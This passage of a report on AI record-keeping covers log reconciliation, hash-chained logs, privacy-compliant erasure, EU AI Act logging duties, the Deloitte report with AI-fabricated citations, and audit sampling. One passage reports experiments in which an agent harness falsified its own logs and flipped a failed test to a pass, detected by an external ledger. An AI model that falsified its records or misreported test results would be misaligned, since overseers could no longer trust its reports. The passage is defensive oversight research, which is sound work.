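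| Logged, not billed | 4 | Made late on 31 March, which was already April on the supplier's clock |
| Logged, not billed | 2 | None found |

The nine calls near the month's end are harmless. The retries and the engineer's tests show two gaps in the logging that the agency can close. The four unexplained calls need investigation, because someone may have used the tool outside the normal process or added false entries. If the log had contained another 13 false entries, both totals would have been 1,000 and comparing them would have shown no discrepancy.

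Suppliers' records can be good enough for this. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of 708 model calls and then retrieved the supplier's stored copies, which matched it exactly. But a bill covers only calls made through the agency's account. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's file into a public chatbot on a personal phone, neither the agency's log nor the supplier's bill will include it. The agency should therefore also reconcile other counts, such as the number of signed refusals against the number of summaries generated.

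An unmatched item does not prove a breach. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The mail server shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. Because people also use that account, nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. Zhao also notes that such claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single email that the agent certainly sent, with no matching approval in a complete approval log, refutes the company's claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every email.

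### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28.

They then kept a second ledger outside the harness to record the harness's traffic with the model and the programs it started. On 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, checking the log against this ledger caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs, so this protection needs much more storage than hashing does. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that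 wrote it.

A second ledger can also contain false information if the harness gives that information to the model. In another experiment, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before the model received it, so the ledger's copy of the conversation also showed a pass. The researchers caught this in all 11 affected runs only because the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code.

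Human approvals are harder to check. In the library by Ojewale and colleagues, the person filling in the form supplies the approver's name, and their design makes signatures optional. Osei could have entered Brandt's name when first filling in the form, and the hash checks would still have passed. Impersonation would be harder if, as Zhao recommends, a separate authorisation server recorded each approval under the approver's own login, along with exactly what that person approved, such as the recipient and the attached file.

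### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

EU privacy law requires organisations to erase personal data once they no longer need it and any legal retention period has ended. Erasing a whole entry from a hash chain looks the same as tampering, because the next entry no longer has a valid predecessor. Designers therefore usually keep personal data outside the chain and store only its hash in the entry. The agency can then delete the claimant's medical file without breaking the chain.

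While the file exists, a reviewer on appeal can hash the copy that the agency produces and confirm that it is exactly what the tool received, and that nobody added the surgeon's letter afterwards. A new scan of the same pages would fail this check. If the agency deletes the file, or stored only the hash to begin with, the hash cannot be used to find out what the summary left out. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) concedes that after erasure an auditor cannot reconstruct the context of a decision.

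A plain hash may not protect privacy either. If an entry contains the hash of a date of birth, anyone can hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and see which one matches. Adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats even a salted hash as personal data. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that deleting the salt should break the link to the person, if the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure.

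The guidelines only partly apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, although the board suggests the same precautions could be useful there. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, criticises the guidelines for not explaining when hashing counts as effective anonymisation. An agency therefore can't be certain the hashes it keeps fall outside data protection law.

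The main alternative is for the agency to encrypt the content and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the encrypted content of old entries, leaves the entries in place and adds a new one to record the deletion. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying an entry's key is not enough, because that key comes from a key for the whole batch and anyone with the batch key can recreate it. Destroying the batch key would make other people's records unreadable too, unless the agency first secured them with a new key. The agency can avoid this problem by giving each claimant a separate key.

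These methods fail if personal details get into the permanent part of the log. If a manager explains an approval by describing a claimant's back injury in the free-form field, the agency cannot remove that medical data without breaking the chain. Even the record of a deletion can contain too much information. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging excessive information about people's erasure requests. It is enough to record when an erasure took place and who authorised it, without repeating what the agency erased.

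## The EU AI Act: which events must be logged and who must keep them

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some records of AI use compulsory. It divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. When a bank rents a credit-scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Most of the record-keeping duties do not apply yet, and they leave out several records that an applicant refused credit would need.

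### Which systems count as high-risk

The logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III adds sensitive uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include public benefits and consumer credit, so the warehouse worker's claim and a personal loan would both come under Annex III.

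A provider can argue that a system used in one of these fields is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The provider must document its argument before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider of a tool that only summarises benefit files might claim the exemption, although a summary that omits the surgeon's letter can influence the decision. The European Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026) of the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

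Annex III does not mention software that drafts police reports, so a European police force could probably adopt a tool like Draft One without triggering any of the duties below. A medical scribe is probably not high-risk either, unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

### What the log has to contain

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, or help the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes all concern how the system behaves. They do not include helping an individual find out why she was refused a loan, though the same log might do so.

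The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to an engineering guide from the aai-institute, so the provider has to work out which events qualify. A credit-scoring company might log the time, the model version, the score and any errors, but not the applicant's income or debts, and argue that this is enough.

Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a street with a police watchlist. This log must include:

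- when each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data, such as a face image, that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. The log must name them but need not include their reasons. It also need not include images that produced no match, so there may be no evidence when the system fails to recognise a wanted person. This seems right, because keeping the face of everyone who walked past would be much more intrusive. A police force would have to measure missed matches through separate tests.

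### Who keeps what, and who may see it

| Article | Who is responsible | What they must keep or do | For how long | Who may see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | The system's lifetime | See Articles 19 and 26 |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | Make human oversight possible and assign people to it | While the system is in use | No separate record |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality-management records and approvals | Ten years after the system goes on the market | National authorities |
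| 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control | An appropriate period, at least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep automatic logs under its control | An appropriate period, at least six months | Market surveillance authorities |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the decision | No period or deadline set | The affected person |

activeMind.legal, a law firm, reproduces the text of Article 19, which ties the appropriate period to the system's intended purpose. Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum, and the article singles out data-protection law as one that might. The deployer's duty in Article 26 has the same minimum, as the compliance guide agentliability-eu explains.

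Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article expressly requires a record that an overseer did anything in a particular case. An auditor might find that a lender has a well-designed override button and a trained loan officer, but no evidence of whether the officer ever considered using it.

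An applicant has no express right to see the logs. An equality body that suspects a lender of discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for records, which the authority can obtain from the provider or deployer. Under the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office can also order companies to preserve data, but only for the systems it supervises itself. These are mainly systems where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The office has five years to impose a fine over these systems, while the minimum period for keeping the logs is six months.

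### When the duties start

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The amendment did not change the wording of the six articles in the table.

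The amendment did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems. If an applicant invoked Article 86 today, a lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. This argument isn't frivolous, though a court might reject it.

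Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a system was already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its provider and deployers only if its design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, this exempts them from Article 86 as well as from the logging duties. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could gain customers for years without having to meet the logging rules. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so how long their systems stay exempt will largely depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits agency's summariser, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

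### The unfinished standards on logging

The European Union justified the postponement partly by saying that technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn general duties into instructions engineers can follow. Two standards deal with logging. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. Organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes the draft as making logs useful for monitoring and audits while addressing security, privacy and performance.

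National standards bodies voted on the draft standard between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. ISO's catalogue then listed it as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production work left. The European edition is forecast for 14 June 2027.

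The EU is also preparing its own logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*. According to iTeh Standards, the draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. It covers terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging in any sector. If the standard is published on time, providers will have about six months to adapt before the duties begin. A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only after the EU has cited the standard in the Official Journal, which could take up some of those six months.

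The European draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may specify which events a credit-scoring system should log, but is less likely to specify what a loan officer should write down about a refusal.

### A refused loan, nine months later

In a hypothetical case, an online lender considers Ilse Maes's application for a €12,000 car loan in March 2028. The lender rents its scoring system from a software company, which runs it on its own servers. The Act applies because the company launched the system in January. The system gives Maes 540 points, 20 below the lender's threshold, and writes a half-page summary of her finances. A loan officer reads the summary and refuses the loan.

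In December, Maes learns that a credit bureau had put a stranger's unpaid debt on her file and corrected the mistake in the summer. She asks the lender whether it refused her because of the debt. If the software company keeps logs for only six months, it deleted hers in September.

| Evidence | Who probably holds it | Does the AI Act require it? | State after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the scoring run | Software company | Yes, for at least six months | May be gone |
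| Credit data the system received | Software company | Not expressly | May be gone, and the bureau has changed its copy |
| The AI's original summary | Either | Not expressly | May be gone |
| The loan officer's reasons | Lender | Not expressly | Exist only if the officer wrote them down |
| Technical documentation | Software company | Yes, for ten years | Available to authorities |

The surviving documentation might show that an unpaid debt typically lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, but not whether the debt was in the data on the day the system scored Maes. The lender could run the system again, but it would use the corrected file and perhaps a newer model. If she now scored 590, this would suggest, but not prove, that the debt had mattered. The warehouse worker, who appealed after eight months, would have had the same problem.

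The lender could still be at fault for not keeping the logs longer. Six months is a minimum, and the period has to suit the system's purpose. People often discover errors in their credit files late and may have years to bring a claim, so six months would be hard to defend for lending. But the Act doesn't set a specific period for credit, and Maes would be arguing about the right one after the evidence was gone.

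Articles 19 and 26 require financial institutions, such as a regulated bank, to keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. That documentation may have to be kept for longer than the ordinary minimum, and supervisors inspect it. This applies only to the records that the bank holds. The software company is not a financial institution, so it has to meet only the ordinary minimum.

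### The lender must explain, but the supplier has the evidence

Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in it and of its main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers every field in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

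Maes can therefore demand an explanation from the lender. The software company does not have to give her one under this article, although it knows far more about how her score was produced. The lender has to keep only the logs under its own control, and it has none to keep if the company never sent it any. Both could follow the retention rules and still leave Maes with an explanation that nobody can check.

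The Act narrows this gap a little. A provider's instructions must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs, a duty the 2026 amendment revised. In this example, its suppliers would include the company whose language model writes the summaries. The Act has no similar clause to help a deployer that receives an Article 86 request.

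The lender therefore has to secure the evidence by contract. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that an AI system often outlasts the customer's contract, which makes it risky to rely on the vendor's logs alone. It would be safest for the software company to send the lender a copy of the inputs, model version, score and summary when each decision is made. The lender could then answer Maes even if it had since changed suppliers or the software company had gone out of business. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is an argument for putting them in the law.

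### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified that right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, and it refused to tell her, partly on the grounds of trade secrets.

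The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over an algorithm or a complex formula would not. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

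This is close to what Maes needs, because she could understand and act on an explanation such as "Without the unpaid debt you would have scored 590". To produce it honestly, someone must know which data the system received and be able to rerun the same version without the debt. The ruling raises the standard for explanations but doesn't set a period for keeping the records needed to produce them.

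BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the ruling should also guide how Article 86 is interpreted, so that an explanation is detailed enough for a consumer to see whether the lender broke the law, for example by having no effective human oversight. This reading is sensible, but Article 86 refers to the AI's role and the "main elements" of a decision, and a court could decide that this wording requires less than the GDPR does.

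Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR may therefore limit its effect, according to an opinion published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. Article 86 is likely to add most where a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR right concerns solely automated decisions. But the boundary is blurred, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

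Which right Maes has, and whether she can use it against the software company or only the lender, may therefore depend on how much the loan officer contributed to the decision. If the officer refuses everyone below 560 points, the score was effectively the decision, but an officer who weighs each file and sometimes overrides the score made the decision personally. A decision record would help settle this, but the AI Act does not expressly require one.

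### Data-protection limits on keeping logs

The AI Act does not change the GDPR's requirement that organisations erase personal data they no longer need. A lender that kept every applicant's bank statements forever in case they proved useful would very likely breach that requirement.

The GDPR doesn't set a fixed maximum, though, and it allows organisations to keep data they need to establish or defend legal claims. If Maes has three years to sue, the lender has good reason to keep the inputs, score and reasons for her refusal for that long, with restricted access. It has less reason to keep full records of approved loans for this purpose, since few people challenge an approval. But an investigator looking for discrimination needs approvals for comparison, so the lender should probably keep a sample of them, with names removed.

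BEUC recommends that lenders and other deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If the lender had written to Maes in March that an unpaid debt had lowered her score, she could have disputed the debt within days, while the logs still existed. The lender would also have needed to keep less data, because the letter would record the main reason. But a lender sending thousands of such letters may use a template that mentions "credit history" and little else.

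### The case for a light minimum

The same six-month minimum covers exam-marking software, border checks, credit scoring and parts of lifts. A long uniform period would force many organisations to store sensitive data that nobody will need. A detailed list of required fields could also become outdated quickly. For example, if lawmakers had required organisations to keep models' reasoning text in 2024, they would have relied on evidence that has since become less trustworthy.

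Small companies are another concern. The European Union notes in the amending law that most of its companies are small or medium-sized and that compliance had been harder than expected. Light general rules can be combined with stricter ones where the stakes justify them, such as those that financial law sets for banks. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a record is worth more when the potential loss is larger.

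The weakness of this argument is that the software company chooses how long to keep the logs while Maes bears most of the loss, so the legal minimum can easily become normal practice. Storage costs are a poor reason to keep logs only for the minimum period. A lender that handled 200,000 applications a year and kept 50 kilobytes of text and figures for each would need 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

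A better rule would leave Article 12 general but tie retention to the time a person has to challenge the decision. California similarly requires police agencies to keep the AI's first draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. For decisions about individuals under Annex III, the required file could be a short record of the data the system received, the system's version, its original output, and the name and reasons of the person who decided. This would add no requirements for the provider of a lift, and a lender could delete its more detailed technical logs after six months.

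## Audit files, bank supervision and consultants' reports: the outside reviewer's test

For more than twenty years, financial auditors have had to keep records that let an outsider follow how they reached a decision. The EU's logging rules do not require such records. The auditors' requirement covers their audits but not the many other reports that large audit firms sell, including one that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025.

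### Deloitte's report on the welfare compliance system

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise unemployed people for missing obligations such as appointments. Deloitte was to check the software's code against the law and the department's policies. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The report cost A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

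Seven weeks later a journalist told the department that some of the report's sources did not seem to exist. The enquiry is among the papers the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It had also cited a journal article that nobody could find and given the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney.

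The journalist wrote again five days later about *Amato*, a 2019 court case over a Robodebt debt. Deloitte's report quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. In the message, included in a second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the journalist wrote that the judge's name is Davies, the orders have no such paragraphs, and the quotation does not appear in them.

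Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI system, for two publishing tasks. The team used AI to shorten a summary of *Amato*, and it entered its source list and draft citations to have the citations completed in a set style. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

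According to the letter, Deloitte had told the employment department the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. She noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, reported that Deloitte would pay a partial refund. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the finance department told senators that it had learned of the errors from the media.

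### What a reader could not reconstruct

Deloitte's explanation does not show how the false sources got into the report. If the source list was complete, as the letter states, either the non-existent books were already on it or a tool added them. A reviewer with the saved input and the tool's unedited output could probably tell which in minutes. The letter describes the input but does not include it.

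It is also unclear whether anyone had read the sources. Deloitte cited Carney's article in support of a modular software design, but the journalist pointed out that the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The second set of papers includes a line-by-line check of the citations, with Deloitte's suggested replacements for some of them. Deloitte suggested replacing the article that nobody could find, supposedly about choice and responsibility in social security, with a real article by the same scholar about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. A source found afterwards may support a claim, but it cannot show what the claim was originally based on.

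Deloitte's two accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with its training and policies. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if the first referred to a quick check by the team and the second to a more senior sign-off. A record of who checked which footnotes, and when, would show whether that was so.

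The department also missed a chance to catch the errors. Three days before delivery, one of its officials sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including three footnotes whose links led to error pages. Those footnotes seem to have cited real documents, but a check of every source at that point would have exposed the invented ones. The official's list runs to footnote 138, and checking that many at five minutes each would take less than twelve hours.

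The corrected version of 26 September gave readers little more information. In its covering letter, Deloitte said it had added the agreed code-analysis tool to the methodology, but did not mention adding the tools used for the citations. Deloitte sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations marked-up copies showing the revisions, in an email headed "Not for distribution". The web page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also revised its summary of *Amato*. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

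Deloitte says the errors do not affect its findings, and this may well be right. Deloitte wrote the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Statement of Assurance* to accompany the report, and it refers mainly to legislation, departmental records, technical briefings and interviews, not academic literature. But several footnotes cite interview records "held on file". The line-by-line check marked these as accurate and noted that they were not public. Outside readers therefore have to take them on trust, and they will be less willing to do so after finding invented books in the footnotes they could check.

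### The age-verification trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) tested ways to check internet users' ages. The trial was for the Australian government, which was about to enforce a minimum age for social media accounts. Its first headline finding was that age checks could be done "privately, efficiently and effectively".

In 2026 the report's citations came into question. According to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance regulator a step closer to stronger investigatory powers*, the organisation initially denied using AI to prepare them, but the Guardian found four that named ChatGPT as their source. Web links copied from ChatGPT often end with a tag that names it, and the tag is easy to overlook when pasting a link into a footnote.

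Tony Allen, the organisation's executive director, told Biometric Update that only three citations were in question and that all three contained ordinary human errors, such as an incorrect document number. He said the sources were real and a correction would follow. An earlier explanation was that the links had worked when the government received the report and had changed since. Fatima Payman, an independent senator, said her own investigation had shown this to be impossible, and called for an apology and a refund. The government said there were a "handful" of errors in 26 pages of citations. Allen said the government plans no further action.

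Allen and the Guardian may be talking about different citations. A tagged link can be accurate, and a mistyped document number may have nothing to do with AI. The tags are good evidence that someone found four links through ChatGPT, so the initial denial was at least too broad. They do not show whether ChatGPT wrote any of the report or whether anyone opened the linked pages. An untagged link is not evidence that a person found the source unaided, because anyone could have deleted the tag before publication.

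A dated list of who found each source, with a saved copy of the page, would have settled both the question about AI and Payman's question about when the links stopped working. It would not have helped a reader judge the trial's main findings, which depend on tests of age-checking products. A few bad references are only weak evidence about the quality of those tests.

### The experienced-auditor test

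In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, requires each file to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the audit procedures, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. The file must also clearly show that the work was done, who did it, who reviewed it and when.

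The international standard, ISA 230, has almost the same test and also covers the significant professional judgements behind the conclusions. Under both standards, an auditor may explain the file orally, but the explanation cannot replace missing documents.

The reviewer in this test knows auditing but not this particular job, so the file doesn't have to explain what revenue is, but it can't rely on a conversation that only the audit team remembers. The PCAOB adapted the idea from a US government auditing standard, and the Federal Register (2004) published the resulting rule.

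The PCAOB's standard did not apply to Deloitte's welfare report, which was not an audit of a listed company's accounts. If Deloitte had followed it anyway, the file would have shown who completed the citations, who checked them and when. The employment department could then have asked for the file instead of relying on letters that contradicted each other.

A good audit file mainly helps people who are allowed to open it. A PCAOB inspector can, but the public normally cannot. Citing evidence as "held on file" may be acceptable in an audit, where an inspector might one day check it, but it is much weaker in a government report that no inspector will examine. For such reports, either the public needs to see more of the evidence, or the government should appoint someone independent to check the file and publish the result.

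The test also assumes that nobody has rewritten the file. In 2016 the PCAOB issued an alert about auditors who had improperly altered their documentation in connection with its inspections, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016). The PCAOB has since cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator. This leaves auditors less time to fill gaps from memory. After the deadline they may add documents, with a name, date and reason, but may not remove any.

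### The file for an AI-assisted contract review

Suppose an auditor needs to know which of a software company's 2,000 customer contracts allow refunds, because the company should not yet count as revenue any money it may have to return. An AI tool reads all the contracts and flags 140. Two members of the audit team read those 140 and find three that the company has treated wrongly. The company corrects its accounts.

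A file note reading "AI contract review completed, three errors corrected", with two sets of initials, would fail the test. An outside auditor would need most of the following.

| What the file should contain | What an outside auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The list of contracts, matched to the company's billing records | Whether any contracts were missing from the start |
| The text the tool received from each contract | Whether a scan was unreadable or an amendment was left out |
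| The tool's exact version, settings and instructions | What it was looking for, for example "refunds" but not "service credits" |
| The unedited result for all 2,000 contracts | Which ones no person read |
| Tests of the tool, including a human reading of some unflagged contracts | How often it misses a refund clause |
| For each flagged contract, who read it, when, and what they concluded | Whether the team did the work, and on what evidence |
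| Cases where the team overruled the tool, with reasons | Whether those judgements were sound |
| The supervisor's name, the date and any questions raised | Whether anyone reviewed the team's work |

The 1,860 contracts that the tool did not flag are the greatest risk. A person will read any contract it flags by mistake and discover the error, but nobody is likely to look for a refund clause it missed. The team should therefore read a random sample of the unflagged contracts. If it reads 59 and finds no refund clauses, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged contracts, or about 93, contain one. Missing that many might be acceptable if the contracts are small, but not if one is worth a tenth of the company's revenue, so the team should read the largest contracts whether or not the tool flagged them.

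Most of this file takes little work to produce, because the software already has the contract texts and results and only has to save them. People have to write the notes on the flagged contracts, but at three minutes each that would add seven hours. An outside auditor could also replay the tool on the saved texts, within the limits that apply to replaying any language model.

### What regulators expect of the firm as a whole

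A firm can have a complete file for every job and still not know whether its AI tools make its audits better or worse. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on using AI in audits and documenting that use, alongside a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before use, but did not formally monitor how their tools affected audit quality. Such a firm might know how many teams used its contract-reading tool, but not whether those teams missed fewer refund clauses than teams without it.

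Bank supervisors have focused more on models than on individual files. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to document their models in enough detail for people unfamiliar with them to understand how they work, their assumptions and their limits. This resembles the experienced-auditor test, except that the reader has to understand a model instead of a finished piece of work.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23. OSFI issued the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI and older statistical models, including those bought from suppliers. OSFI expects each institution to keep an inventory of its models, rate how risky each one is, have people independent of the developers review it, and monitor it in use. Riskier models should get closer scrutiny.

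Suppose a Canadian bank uses an AI tool to summarise loan applications. An OSFI examiner should be able to find out from the bank's records of the tool who approved the current version, for which kinds of loan, and what its known weaknesses are. Those records would not show why the bank refused a particular applicant, or whether the loan officer read anything except the summary. The bank could therefore control its model well and still be unable to explain an individual refusal. The examiner would have to look at individual files to find out whether staff used the tool properly.

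### Walkthroughs and sampling

Auditors have three common ways of testing whether staff followed a process. Suppose a benefits agency requires a second caseworker to compare each AI summary with the medical evidence before the agency refuses a claim.

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one refused claim from the application to the final letter, using the same screens and documents as the staff and asking them what they do at each step. The auditor might find that the software lets the first caseworker send the refusal before the second has finished, or that the second sees only the summary. A walkthrough is a good way to find a badly designed process, but following one claim cannot show how often staff skip a step, and staff may be more careful with an auditor beside them.

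Sampling addresses how often it happens. Suppose a share p of all files skipped the second review, and the auditor picks n files at random. The chance that a single file was properly reviewed is 1 − p, so the chance that all n were is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped review, the auditor needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

If 1% of files skipped review, n comes to 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 files.

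| Share of files that skipped review | Random files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 59 files is therefore fairly weak evidence of good practice. If 1% of files had not been reviewed, the sample would include at least one of them only 45% of the time. In an agency that refuses 100,000 claims a year, that 1% would be 1,000 refusals without the required check.

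An auditor who finds no skipped reviews in a sample of 299 files can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the auditor finds one, that limit rises to about 1.6%, and the more urgent task is to find out why that file skipped review.

The number of files an auditor needs to check depends on the agency's size when the agency is small, but hardly at all once it has many thousands of files. If five of a small agency's 500 files skipped review, a sample of 225 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because it covers nearly half of the files.

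These figures hold only if the auditor, rather than managers, chooses the files at random from a complete list. The list should come from the refusal letters the agency sent, because the AI tool's own log may be incomplete.

Random sampling can also be an inefficient way to find a local problem. Suppose one office handles 2% of the agency's files and skips review for half of them, while every other office follows the rule. Reviews are then skipped for 1% of files across the agency, and an auditor would need 299 random files for a 95% chance of finding one. But if complaints or unusually fast decisions point to that office, five random files from it would give a 97% chance.

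Finally, the formula assumes that the auditor recognises every skipped review in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. If every skipped review has a signed form that looks exactly like the form for a real review, no sample of forms will reveal any.

### Re-performance, and what a signed checklist cannot establish

In re-performance, the auditor repeats the step. Here, the auditor compares the summary with the medical evidence, both as they stood on the day of the review, and checks whether the result matches what the second caseworker recorded. If the caseworker signed that the summary was complete and the auditor finds that it left out a surgeon's letter, the review failed, whatever the form shows.

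Re-performance is much slower than checking signatures, so auditors usually do it for fewer files. It also cannot prove that a review took place, because if the summary was complete, a caseworker who signed without looking would have recorded the same result as one who read every page. Planting realistic errors in some summaries, as suggested earlier for police reports, would help tell the two apart.

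When the PCAOB adopted its documentation rule, it explained that auditors should support completed and initialled steps with proper documentation in their working papers. A signed checklist shows that someone using a particular account declared a step complete. It does not show that the account's owner was using it, that they opened the evidence, or that they did so before the decision rather than in a batch at the end of the month. The drafters of the Robodebt proposal filled in a checklist, but a completed checklist does not show that it included every step that mattered.

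Suppose the auditor samples 299 refused claims and finds a signed form in every one. Based on the forms alone, compliance is 100%. But the document system's access log shows that in 36 cases the second caseworker never opened the medical evidence. The review could have happened in the other 263 cases (88%), though a caseworker may open a document without reading it. The auditor then checks the summaries against the medical evidence in 60 of these cases and finds six that omitted an important medical fact.

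Those six caseworkers might have read carelessly, or noticed the gap and thought it unimportant. A one-line note on each document, written when they checked it, would be better evidence than anything they tell the auditor now.

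## Hiring tools in New York City: why outsiders could not tell who complied

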